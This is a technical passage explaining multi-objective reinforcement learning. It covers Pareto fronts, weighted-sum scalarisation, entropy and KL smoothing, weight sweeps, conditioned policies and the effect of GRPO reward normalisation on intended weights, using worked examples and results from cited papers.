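No weight can be negative, because if wᵢ were negative, raising the i-th entry of d would eventually push w·d below c. D contains points as close to J* as we like, so w·J* ≥ c. J* is also in the value set, so w·J* ≤ c. Therefore w·J* = c, the highest weighted sum that any policy can reach.

This proof allows some of the weights to be zero. If the value set were a round disc, its topmost point would be Pareto optimal but would maximise the weighted sum only for the weights (0, 1). This cannot happen in a polytope, because its sides are flat. Grand-Clément proves this with a linear program that maximises the unweighted sum of the returns over the value set, subject to doing at least as well as J* on each objective. J* is the only feasible point, since any other would dominate it. By duality, each constraint then has a multiplier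 λᵢ ≥ 0 such that J* maximises the weighted sum with weights 1 + λᵢ, which are all positive.

### A two-state example

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show why the existence of suitable weights is less useful than it sounds. Their example has two states, two actions (here called A and B) and a discount factor of 0.5. Under either action, the agent stays in its current state or moves to the other with equal probability.

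| State | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

An agent that starts in state 1 makes 1.5 discounted visits to state 1 and 0.5 to state 2, whichever actions it takes. Always taking A therefore earns 1.5 × (1, 5) + 0.5 × (10, 1) = (6.5, 8). The next table gives the return vectors of all four deterministic policies and the values of the first weight, w₁, that select them.

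| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Return vector | First weight that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| A | A | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| B | A | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| B | B | (10, 2.5) | none |

B is better in state 1 only when w₁ is above 1/2, and in state 2 only when w₁ is below 1/6, so no weights favour B in both states. None of the other three deterministic policies dominates "always B", but a randomised policy that takes A in state 1 with probability 5/12 and always takes A in state 2 does, with a return of (10, 4.5).

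The value set is a parallelogram with these four return vectors as its corners. Its Pareto optimal points lie on two edges, one from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) and the other from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2). Every point between the corners on these edges requires a randomised policy, so nearly all Pareto optimal return vectors do. However, maximising the weighted sum selects a corner for nearly every weight vector.

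Suppose the designer wants (9.5, 5), halfway along the longer edge. With w₁ = 0.49 the best policy earns (6.5, 8), and with w₁ = 0.51 it earns (12.5, 2). With w₁ = 0.5, every policy on the edge has a weighted return of 7.25. The two actions in state 1 are then equally good, so their advantages are zero and the exact policy gradient does not favour any mix of them. Sampling noise, the starting point and the rule for breaking ties determine which mix training produces. Qiu and colleagues give a simpler case, with two actions that earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every policy is Pareto optimal, and all policies tie at equal weights.

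In the two-state example, randomising in one state is enough to reach any point on an edge. With more objectives, the flat sides have more dimensions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves similar results for long-run averages and finds that the best policy for a nonlinear goal may have to randomise in as many states as there are objectives.

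Lu and colleagues also use the example to show that a policy can look undominated if a rival has to do at least as well from every starting state at once. An agent that tosses a fair coin in both states earns (8.25, 5.25) from state 1. Changing its behaviour in only one state always improves one objective at the expense of the other. Raising the probability of A in both states can improve both objectives from state 1, but only if the rise in state 2 is between 2.4 and 12 times the rise in state 1. From state 2, the ratio must be between 0.27 and 1.33. The ranges do not overlap, so no change improves both objectives from both starting states, although the policy is not Pareto optimal from either state alone. Lu and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy, as it does here, a policy that is Pareto optimal from one starting state is Pareto optimal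 from all of them.

### Adding a concave term

To break the ties, Lu and colleagues add a bonus αf(π(s)) to every objective at each step, where f is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities. A mix of two different sets of probabilities therefore always has a higher f than the average of their f values. They mainly use entropy for f, which raises the weighted reward by α times the entropy because the weights sum to one.

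With the bonus, each positive weight vector has exactly one best return vector. Two policies with different returns cannot tie for the best score, because they would choose differently in some state that both visit, and averaging their action probabilities there would give a policy with the same weighted reward and a higher bonus. Lu and colleagues also prove that the best return vector changes continuously with the weights and that every Pareto optimal vector of the modified problem is best for some weights.

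In the two-state example, actions do not affect which state comes next, so the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(w·r/α). The returns below exclude the bonus.

| First weight | Best returns without a bonus | Best returns with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | (6.5, 8) | (9.21, 5.25) |
| 0.50 | anywhere on the edge | (9.46, 5.01) |
| 0.51 | (12.5, 2) | (9.70, 4.77) |

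The designer can now come close to (9.5, 5), and a small error in the weights does little harm. But the policy also randomises where it should not. With w₁ = 1/3 it earns (6.59, 7.67), while a policy on the edge earns (6.59, 7.91). A smaller α reduces this loss but brings back the sharp jumps.

In a one-step problem, this bonus is the same as the entropy term of a composite loss. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference that gives every action some probability also makes the best policy unique, so language-model training with either term already includes a version of this fix. The fix works only if the deployed model samples its answers, because always taking the most probable action makes the policy deterministic again.

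Lu and colleagues used the bonus in an algorithm called concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL). It trains one network for many weight vectors and is based on soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards entropy. On the two-state example, the estimates from a learner without the bonus jumped between corners and wrongly showed a smooth transition between two of them. With α = 0.1 most of the fluctuations disappeared, and with α = 0.5 the estimates were nearly perfect.

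On each of four simulated robots, CAPQL had a higher weighted return than three earlier methods, averaged over five runs per method. Its results also varied much less between runs than those of the closest competitor. Two of the three competitors had to choose from a coarse grid of actions, which may partly explain their lower returns. A more important limitation is that some corner always attains the highest weighted return, so a higher average is evidence that CAPQL learns more reliably, not that it reaches the trade-offs between corners.

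The right α also ranged from 0.005 for the Humanoid robot to 0.2 for Hopper. On Hopper, raising it to 0.8 lowered final performance.

### Deterministic policies and concave fronts

Among deterministic policies, a weighted sum cannot find Pareto optimal ones in concave parts of the front, where it dents inwards. Many papers report this limitation, and Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call it fundamental. Lu and colleagues reply that the value set of stationary policies is convex, so there are no dents, but this result requires randomised policies.

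We can see both results by changing the third action in the three-action problem from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.4). No weights select it now, because it always scores 0.4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 0.5. If the agent must always pick the same action, no weights select the third action even though it is Pareto optimal, since neither of the others dominates it. If the agent may randomise, the third action is no longer Pareto optimal, because an even mix of the first two earns (0.5, 0.5) on average and dominates it.

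| Third action | Pareto optimal among deterministic policies? | Pareto optimal among randomised policies? | First weight that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | Yes | Yes | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | 0.5 only, in a three-way tie |
| (0.4, 0.4) | Yes | No | None |

Qiu and colleagues state that, with randomised policies, the solutions across all positive weights are exactly the Pareto optimal policies. The same proposition covers deterministic policies, for which every solution is still Pareto optimal but some Pareto optimal policies may be left out.

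Whether randomising is acceptable depends on the task. The even mix has better expected returns than the (0.4, 0.4) action, but half its replies are completely unsafe and the other half are useless. A designer who would rather have a mediocre reply every time cares about each outcome, not only the average, and no weighted sum of expected returns can express that preference. Grand-Clément adds that a randomised policy may be hard to explain in fields such as healthcare.

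Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) still make the older claim in *The Operable Pareto Front*, which studies drones that carry computing equipment and must balance energy use against delay. They argue that discrete choices, such as which drone serves which user, make the set of attainable returns non-convex, so that some schedules cannot be reached with any weights. Their argument holds for fixed schedules. Randomising between schedules would make the set of average returns convex, but meeting an energy budget on average is little help to a drone that must stay within it on every flight.

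### Experiments on discrete problems

The standard test for this limitation is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures on a grid. The two objectives are treasure value and time, and the more valuable treasures are further away. The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto optimal among deterministic policies, and the whole front is concave. Van Moffaert and colleagues found that Q-learning with a weighted sum discovered only two of the ten policies, those leading to the nearest and furthest treasures, while Q-learning with the Tchebycheff function discovered eight.

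Shah and Jeewa repeated the comparison in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (November 2025) and added Pareto Q-learning, which learns many undominated policies in a single run without using weights. They trained the two scalarised methods with eleven weight vectors for 400,000 steps each and averaged all results over ten runs. In the table, "distance to the front" measures how far the ten optimal policies are from those each method found.

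| Deep Sea Treasure | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | Pareto Q-learning | All ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Distance to the front | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

Pareto Q-learning also settled after about 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the other two. If only deterministic policies count, it clearly won.

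If the submarine may randomise, it needs only the two policies that the weighted sum found. Their discounted returns are (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), with treasure value first and time second. The submarine can choose between them at random in its starting cell. An even mix earns about (9.8, −4.8), which dominates one of the other eight policies, with returns of (6.78, −7.46). Because the front is concave throughout, each of the other seven is also dominated by some mix. The hypervolume of all the mixes is about 845, which is more than all ten deterministic policies achieve together.

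The Tchebycheff method found eight policies in 2013 but only three in 2025. The reason for this is less clear, but it may be instability. Van Moffaert and colleagues obtained six different policies from a single weight vector, and Shah and Jeewa report that both scalarised methods often found good policies during training and later lost them. Because the Tchebycheff score is not additive over time, Q-learning has no general guarantee of optimising it.

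Shah and Jeewa's other test was Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shape and the true front is unknown. It had too many states and actions for Pareto Q-learning. With 64 weight vectors, the weighted sum found 12 policies with a hypervolume of 71.38, while the Tchebycheff method found 9 with a hypervolume of 49. (These policy counts come from the paper's table, but its text gives 14 and 11.) Shah and Jeewa regard the repeated solutions as wasted computation. We should expect this repetition from a polytope, because a whole range of weights selects the same corner.

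### Policies represented by neural networks

The convexity proof assumes that the agent can choose its action probabilities freely in each state. A neural network may not be able to, because the same parameters determine its behaviour in every state. The first half of the theory still holds among the policies the network can represent. If all the weights are positive and training finds the policy in this set with the highest weighted return, no other policy in the set dominates it, although one outside the set might.

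For example, suppose a network cannot distinguish the two states in Lu and colleagues' example, so it takes A with the same probability in both. It can earn any point on the line from (6.5, 8) to (10, 2.5). With w₁ = 0.7, its best choice is "always B", which earns (10, 2.5). That is Pareto optimal for this network, but a less restricted policy can earn (10, 4.5), as we saw earlier.

The second half of the theory can fail. Take the three-action problem with a third action of (0.4, 0.4), and suppose that a very small network has only one parameter p. It picks the first action with probability p², the second with probability (1 − p)² and the third with probability 2p(1 − p). Raising p always improves the first objective and worsens the second, so every value of p gives a Pareto optimal policy within this class. With equal weights the score is

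0.5 − 0.2p(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5 and highest at p = 0 and p = 1. Other weights also put the maximum at one of the two ends. No weights select any of the policies in between, even though all of them randomise. Randomisation is therefore not enough by itself to make every trade-off reachable.

A weighted sum can sometimes reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off even when the value set is not convex, because only the set's outer boundary matters. In Grand-Clément's example of two worlds with different dynamics, the return vectors of stationary policies form a curve. This curve is not a convex set, but it bends outwards, so each of its points is best for some weights.

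The theorems here do not settle which case applies to a large network. If the network can closely approximate every stationary policy of a finite problem, its value set is nearly the same as in the exact theory, so any dents in it should be small. Lu and colleagues' proofs cover finite states and actions, but their robot experiments used continuous ones and did not measure the shape of the value set.

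A designer can get around the problem by training two policies and choosing between them at random at the start of each episode. The expected returns are a weighted average of the two return vectors, whatever shape the value set has. To get (9.5, 5) in the two-state example, we could train one policy with w₁ = 0.4 and another with w₁ = 0.6 and use each in half the episodes. The agent must keep the same policy for the whole episode, and the designer has to store both. If every episode needs a balanced result, mixing will not help, and the designer needs a different objective.

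## Choosing the weights

A weight is meaningful only with the unit of the reward it multiplies. Roijers and colleagues define it as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the weighted sum, so the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. With weights (0.6, 0.4), one unit of the first objective is worth 1.5 units of the second, so the best policy gives up a unit of the first if that gains more than 1.5 units of the second.

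### Exchange rates and units

Suppose a language model receives a safety reward between 0 and 1 and a quality reward between 0 and 100. With weights of 0.5 each, going from completely unsafe to completely safe adds as much to the total as one point of quality. An unsafe reply with a quality of 72 then scores 36, higher than a safe reply with a quality of 70, which scores 35.5. For the two ranges to count equally, safety needs 100 times the weight of quality, or weights of about 0.99 and 0.01.

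The same thing happens in the three-action problem if the designer switches to reporting helpfulness in per cent. The reward vectors become (100, 0), (0, 1) and (60, 0.6). Equal weights now select the first action, which scores 50, instead of the balanced third action, which scores 30.3. The third action is best only when the first weight is between 0.0066 and 0.0148, so a sweep in steps of 0.1 misses it. Multiplying a reward by 100 therefore requires dividing its weight by 100 to keep the same trade-off.

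Totals also depend on how often the agent receives each reward. A reward of up to 1 per step can total 200 over a 200-step episode, while a reward of up to 1 given only at the end can total at most 1. Comparing whole return vectors is therefore a safer way to set weights. If the designer would give up at most 2 points of quality for 0.1 more safety, the weight on safety should be 20 times the weight on quality.

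Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step does not change the best policy if every episode has the same length. If lengths vary, this favours shorter or longer episodes, depending on the constant's sign, and may change the best policy.

### How the best returns change with the weights

Let V(w) be the highest weighted return that any policy can reach:

V(w) = max_π w·J(π)

For one fixed policy, w·J(π) is linear in w. V is the upper surface of all these linear functions, and this makes it convex. To prove this, take two weight vectors u and v and a number λ between 0 and 1:

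V(λu + (1 − λ)v) = max_π [ λ u·J(π) + (1 − λ) v·J(π) ] ≤ λV(u) + (1 − λ)V(v)

The inequality holds because no policy scores more than V(u) under u or more than V(v) under v. In a finite problem, the value set has finitely many corners, and one of them is always best, so V is also piecewise linear. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal value of every state is convex and piecewise linear in the weights.

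The slope of V is the return vector of the best policy. If π is best for w, it can still earn u·J(π) under any other weights u, so

V(u) ≥ V(w) + (u − w)·J(π)

The right-hand side is a flat surface that touches V at w and never rises above it, so J(π) is the gradient of V wherever V has one. In the three-action problem, V equals 1 − w₁ for w₁ up to 0.4, 0.6 for w₁ between 0.4 and 0.6, and w₁ above that. The slopes on these intervals are −1, 0 and 1, which are the values of J₁ − J₂ for the best action on each interval, because w₂ = 1 − w₁.

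It follows that raising one weight alone can never lower that objective. Let π be best for w, and let π′ be best after weight i rises by δ. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weights:

w·J(π) ≥ w·J(π′)

w·J(π′) + δJᵢ(π′) ≥ w·J(π) + δJᵢ(π)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the weighted sums and leaves δ( Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) ) ≥ 0. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the value set, so it also covers deterministic policies and small networks. If several weights change at once, the same argument gives (w′ − w)·(J(π′) − J(π)) ≥ 0.

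### A test for faulty training

If an objective falls after its own weight rises, at least one of the two policies is not optimal, and the fall is not evidence of a trade-off between the objectives. If objective i falls by d when its weight rises by δ, the two policies' shortfalls from their best weighted returns add up to at least δ × d.

For example, suppose a run with weights (0.5, 0.5) in the three-action problem earns (0.6, 0.6), and a run with weights (0.7, 0.5) earns (0.3, 0.8). The first return fell by 0.3 although its weight rose by 0.2, so the total shortfall across the two runs is at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The actual total is 0.11, all from the second run, which scored 0.61 when the third action would have scored 0.72.

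The usual cause is that training stopped too early or reached a local optimum. Normalisation may also have changed the weights used in the update. Before drawing either conclusion, the designer should check that the fall is larger than the noise in the measured returns. The designer can remove all violations with little compute by scoring every policy in the sweep under every weight vector and keeping the best policy for each vector.

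A policy that ignores the weights also passes the test, so passing does not prove that training worked. Park and colleagues report an experiment where a training failure is visible in another way. An agent in a maze can collect one object of the first type and three of the second. Collecting all four is the only Pareto optimal outcome, so it is best under every positive weight vector. Deep Q-learning with equal weights collected an average of 0.76 objects of the first type and 2.56 of the second, while a method that adjusted the weights during training collected 0.96 and 2.88. Equal weights set a correct target here, and better training would have improved both objectives.

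### Smoothing the jumps

An entropy bonus or a KL penalty smooths the jumps at breakpoints, and its strength, τ, determines how much. In a one-step problem, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp( w·r(y)/τ ), so changing wⱼ changes the log-probability of y by

∂ log π(y) / ∂wⱼ = ( rⱼ(y) − Jⱼ ) / τ

The average reward Jⱼ appears because the probabilities must still sum to one. Multiplying by π(y) rᵢ(y) and adding over all y gives the sensitivity of one objective to another's weight:

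∂Jᵢ / ∂wⱼ = Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / τ

The covariance is over replies sampled from the current best policy, so a designer can estimate it from one finished run. Raising the weight on one reward also raises the average of another if the two tend to be high in the same replies, and lowers it if one tends to be high where the other is low. When an objective's own weight rises, its average reward changes at a rate equal to the reward's variance divided by τ, which is never negative.

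In the earlier three-action problem with an even reference, τ = 0.1 and equal weights, the best policy picks the third action 58% of the time. Under this policy, each reward has a variance of 0.108, and their covariance is −0.104. Raising only the first weight by 0.01 therefore raises the first return by about 0.011 and lowers the second by about 0.010. Moving 0.01 of weight from the second objective to the first about doubles both changes.

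| First weight | Best returns without a penalty | Best returns with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0, 1) | (0.17, 0.88) |
| 0.4 | anywhere from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.6) | (0.34, 0.75) |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.56, 0.56) |
| 0.6 | anywhere from (0.6, 0.6) to (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.34) |
| 0.7 | (1, 0) | (0.88, 0.17) |

If the weights sum to one and τ is 0.1, the first return rises by about 2 per unit of weight at both w₁ = 0.4 and w₁ = 0.5. When τ is 0.01, the rate is 15 at w₁ = 0.4 and 0.005 at w₁ = 0.5. When the penalty is weak (small τ), the return may therefore barely change over a wide range of weights and then change suddenly.

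The covariance formula is for one-step problems. For longer ones, Park and colleagues prove that adding an entropy bonus to the objective makes its optimal value continuously differentiable in the weights.

The test for faulty training still works with a penalty as long as the designer raises one weight and keeps the other weights and τ fixed, because the penalty terms cancel when we add the two inequalities. If the weights must sum to one, raising one weight lowers others relative to τ, and the test can fail. For example, if the second reward is always ten times the first, moving weight from the second to the first shrinks the total reward relative to the penalty. The policy then moves back towards the reference, and the first return can fall even if training is perfect.

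### Placing the weights in a sweep

When the right exchange rate is unknown, a designer can train policies for many weight vectors and choose among the results. The simplest plan is an even grid, which with steps of 0.1 has 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Shi, Agapitos and colleagues (2024), in *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that a grid chosen in advance needs small steps to find a good set of policies.

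We can work out how much a grid may lose. If the best policies differ by at most B on any objective, then using the policy for w under weights u costs at most

B × Σᵢ |uᵢ − wᵢ|

For two objectives and a grid with steps of 0.1, the nearest grid point is at most 0.05 away in each weight, so the loss is at most 0.1B. This bound applies only to the weighted return, and the separate returns can still jump at a breakpoint.

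A grid also wastes runs, because many neighbouring weights have the same best policy. Optimistic linear support places each new run where it could improve the results most. Its target is a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weight vector. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, argue that such a set is sufficient for a large class of problems and has a structure that makes it more efficient to compute. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, give the procedure in this form:

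1. Train a policy for each extreme weight vector, where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best policy found so far changes.
3. For each corner weight w, calculate the highest score an undiscovered policy could have. This is the largest w·x over all vectors x with u·x ≤ V(u) for every weight vector u already used in training. Subtract the best known score to get the possible improvement.
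4. Train at the corner weight with the largest possible improvement. If this finds a new return vector, add it and update the corner weights.
5. Stop when no possible improvement is larger than a chosen tolerance ε.

The following table applies the procedure to the three-action problem.

| Run | Weights | Returns found | Largest possible improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | not yet bounded |
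| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.08 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.6) | nothing better | 0.08 |
| 5 | (0.6, 0.4) | nothing better | 0 |

After two runs, we know that neither return can exceed 1. An undiscovered policy could therefore score up to 1 at equal weights, while the known policies score 0.5. The third run shows that the two returns cannot add up to more than 1.2. At weights (0.4, 0.6), the highest-scoring return vector within all three limits is (0.2, 1), which scores 0.68, while the best known policy scores 0.6. A designer with a tolerance of 0.1 could stop here, because at any weights an undiscovered policy can score at most 0.08 more than the best known one.

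Checking the corner weights is enough because the known score is linear between neighbouring corners, while the true V is convex. V minus the known score is therefore also convex, so it is largest at one of the two corners. Alegre and colleagues state that the number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of return vectors in the coverage set plus the number of its corner weights. If each run comes within ε of its best score, the final set is within ε of the best score for all weights.

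This guarantee is hard to obtain with neural networks. The limits in step 3 assume that each earlier run found the true optimum. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deep Q-learning provides no such bound, so they use the possible improvement only as a rule of thumb for choosing the next run. If an early run does not reach the optimum, the limits are too tight, and the procedure may skip a weight vector with a better policy.

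Later runs can start from networks trained for nearby weights. Mossalam and colleagues found that copying the nearest network but resetting its last layer worked better than copying all of it. Full copying increased the error most when the copied network already had an optimal policy.

Alegre and colleagues also combine the stored policies. Each policy has a separate value estimate for every objective, so the agent can score all the stored policies' actions under any new weights. In each state, it takes the action with the highest score across all the policies. In Deep Sea Treasure, combining three policies this way was enough to recover the complete coverage set. On a robot arm with four objectives, the method solved the problem after five runs, while competing methods had not matched it after fifteen. On another task, a competing method that always trains for the weights with the worst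 current score did better in the first five runs but then stopped improving, so the best choice may depend on how many runs are available.

Shi and colleagues choose weights by predicting how much hypervolume would increase with further training at each setting, with a bonus for uncertain predictions. Their method outperformed several others on simulated robots, but because hypervolume is higher when solutions cover a wide range of trade-offs, the method may favour weights that a designer would never use.

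If the policy must be deterministic, no choice of weights reaches a concave part of the front. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) replaces weights with reference points. Each run searches for a policy that beats a given point on every objective, and whether or not it finds one, the result rules out part of the remaining space. At every step, the method gives an upper bound on the distance to any undiscovered solution. If each return ranges from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, the method needs at most 19 runs for two objectives and 271 for three.

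### One policy for all weights

A designer can train one network that takes the weights as an input, instead of a separate policy for each weight vector. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a typical procedure. The program draws a random weight vector at the start of each episode, and the policy receives it together with the state. The update then uses the same weights to combine the objectives. After training, the user can switch to any weights without retraining.

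The main danger is that the network learns to behave in nearly the same way for all weights. To prevent this, the paper draws a second weight vector w′ close to w and adds the penalty

( KL( π(·|s, w) ‖ π(·|s, w′) ) − α Σᵢ |wᵢ − w′ᵢ| )²

The penalty pushes the difference in behaviour towards a fixed multiple, α, of the difference in weights. Without it, the policy on the Humanoid robot gave only one trade-off.

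However, the exact optimal policy does not change in proportion to the weights. In the three-action problem, it stays the same for weights from 0.4 to 0.6 and changes suddenly at both ends of that range. A strong penalty would therefore make the policy vary where it should stay fixed, so the designer has to balance variety against a small loss in the weighted return.

The next table compares the paper's method with the best of five earlier methods on each measure. Expected utility is the average weighted return over many weight vectors. Each row uses its own scale. The number after each robot's name shows how many objectives there are.

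| Task | Hypervolume, best earlier method | Hypervolume, new method | Expected utility, best earlier method | Expected utility, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 2.34 | 2.48 |
| Hopper, 3 | 1.70 | 2.20 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Ant, 2 | 1.17 | 2.88 | 2.16 | 3.98 |
| Ant, 3 | 1.08 | 3.65 | 1.36 | 2.22 |
| Humanoid, 2 | 2.08 | 4.03 | 3.67 | 5.56 |
| Building control, 9 | 6.38 | 7.77 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

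The gain in expected utility was large for Ant and Humanoid but under 2% for building control. Every method had the same budget of five million steps, so methods that train many separate policies had to divide it among those policies. According to the paper, two of the earlier methods used six to eight times more steps in their original tests than their reports stated. The comparison is strong evidence for sharing one network when data is limited, but it does not show how a conditioned policy compares with a policy trained on the whole budget for a single known weight vector.

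A policy can also have a high hypervolume but respond poorly to some of the requested weights, since dominated solutions do not reduce hypervolume. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands, therefore adds two measures. One is the share of the policy's solutions that none of its other solutions dominate. The other, the ordering score, measures how consistently the results follow the requested weights. In the experiments, a network designed for graphs greatly improved hypervolume on large problems, but this wider coverage traded off against following the weights for each objective.

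The monotonicity test is especially convenient for a conditioned policy, because the designer can try many weight vectors without training again.

### Weights from a required level

Sometimes the designer knows what level one objective must reach but not what it is worth. Suppose the task is to maximise J₁ with J₂ at least c. The standard method adds a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the requirement and maximises

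J₁ + λ( J₂ − c )

The constant λc does not affect the choice of policy, so this is a weighted sum with weights (1, λ). At the solution, λ is the amount of J₁ that the agent must give up for each extra unit of J₂.

In the three-action problem, suppose safety must be at least 0.8. The best policy chooses the second and third actions equally often and earns (0.3, 0.8). Along this edge of the value set, raising safety by 0.4 lowers helpfulness by 0.6, so λ = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Rescaling the weights (1, λ) to sum to one gives (0.4, 0.6).

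But these weights are a breakpoint, and any requirement between 0.6 and 1 gives the same multiplier, so maximising the weighted sum may still produce a policy that misses the requirement.

In the example, adding a KL penalty towards the even policy solves this. With τ = 0.1, weights of (1, 1.506) give a single best policy, with returns of (0.30, 0.80), and an error of 0.1 in the second weight changes the safety return by only about 0.04. The designer can find the second weight, λ, by repeatedly halving the search range. After training with a trial value, the designer raises λ if J₂ is too low and reduces it if J₂ is higher than necessary. This works because J₂ never falls as λ rises. Other methods update λ during training, so the weights are no longer fixed.

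Park and colleagues use the same theory to maximise the lowest return. The weights for this goal are those that minimise V(w). In the three-action problem, V has its minimum of 0.6 for every w₁ from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.6 is also the highest return that both objectives can reach together.

The learned method was tested on a simulated junction with one objective for the waiting time on each of four roads. More traffic came from the north and south, so equal weights served the roads unequally, and the worst-served road had a return of −2,397. The learned method raised this to −1,455, with average weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west.

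### Learning weights and objectives from comparisons

People may find it easier to compare two outcomes than to state an exchange rate. If the rewards are already known, we can estimate the weights from such choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring outcome A to outcome B is

σ( w·( r(A) − r(B) ) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The ratios of the fitted weights give the exchange rates, and their overall size shows how consistent the choices are. In the three-action problem, a consistent person who prefers the third action to both others must have a first weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Further comparisons of these three actions cannot narrow the range, but all the weights in it select the same action.

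Learning the objectives themselves is much harder. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies comparisons with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better on a different objective. In the paper's model, the total of the differences between the options determines how likely a clear preference is, and the spread of those differences across the objectives determines how likely "incomparable" is.

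Enough varied comparisons provably always identify the sum of the objectives. What else they can identify depends on the number of objectives.

With two objectives, the data identifies each one except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. Differences of (3, −1) and (−1, 3) have the same total and spread, so they lead to the same answers. Differences of (5, −3) have the same total but twice the spread, so a person half as sensitive to conflict would give the same answers as someone with differences of (3, −1).

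With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well. The disagreement between three objectives is a vector in a plane, and the answers depend only on its length. Rotating the vector gives new objectives with the same predictions, so more comparisons of this kind do not help determine which set is correct.

These ambiguities change what the weights mean. If the analyst assumes twice the true sensitivity to conflict, weights of (0.8, 0.2) on the two learned objectives have the same effect as (0.65, 0.35) on the real ones, or (0.35, 0.65) if the labels are swapped.

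Some guarantees remain if the analyst does not underestimate the sensitivity. Drago and colleagues prove that equal weights on the learned objectives always select the same policies as equal weights on the real ones. With three objectives, every policy selected by weights close enough to equal is also Pareto optimal for the real objectives. Weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are close enough, but weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) may select policies that are only approximately Pareto optimal.

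The proofs assume that the number of objectives is known and that each objective is a linear function of known features. The ambiguity arises partly because the model uses only the total and the spread, so other kinds of feedback could reveal more. For example, asking separately which reply is safer and which is more helpful would give each objective its own data and name. The designer would still have to choose their relative weights.

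## Keeping the intended weights when rewards are normalised

Programs that train language models usually rescale the rewards before each update. Depending on where the rescaling happens, it can change the ratio between the objectives, the importance of each prompt, or both. A designer who chose weights of 0.7 and 0.3 may therefore be training with quite different ones.

### How GRPO scores a group

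When GRPO compares the G completions for a prompt, the usual practice with several rewards is to add them first. Completion j then has the weighted total Rⱼ = w·rⱼ, and its advantage is

Aⱼ = ( Rⱼ − mean(R) ) / ( std(R) + ε )

The mean and standard deviation are over the G totals for that prompt, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Subtracting the mean reward does not change the objective, but dividing by the standard deviation does, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They study a single pass-or-fail reward where k of the G completions in a group pass, so the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The size of the update is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. In a group of eight, σ is 0.33 when one completion passes and 0.5 when four pass. Other things equal, the update from the group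 with one pass is 66% as large as the update from the group with four passes with the division, and 44% as large without it.

In large groups, the division makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p. The same gain in p then counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

All the completions in a group share one divisor, so the ratio between the objectives stays as the designer set it for every prompt. The division does change the balance between prompts, which can indirectly affect the objectives. For example, if safety varies mostly on prompts where the completions have similar total rewards, the division gives safety more influence across the dataset.

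Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the overall size of the weights, because doubling them all doubles both the differences and the standard deviation. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, its strength relative to the reward on each prompt is β times the group's standard deviation, so the penalty weakens as the completions' totals become more alike.

### Two completions and two pass-or-fail rewards

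Suppose GRPO samples two completions and adds two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights. If one completion fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation (with G − 1 in the denominator) is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second completion passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2. Their differences from the mean and their standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two completions, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the totals.

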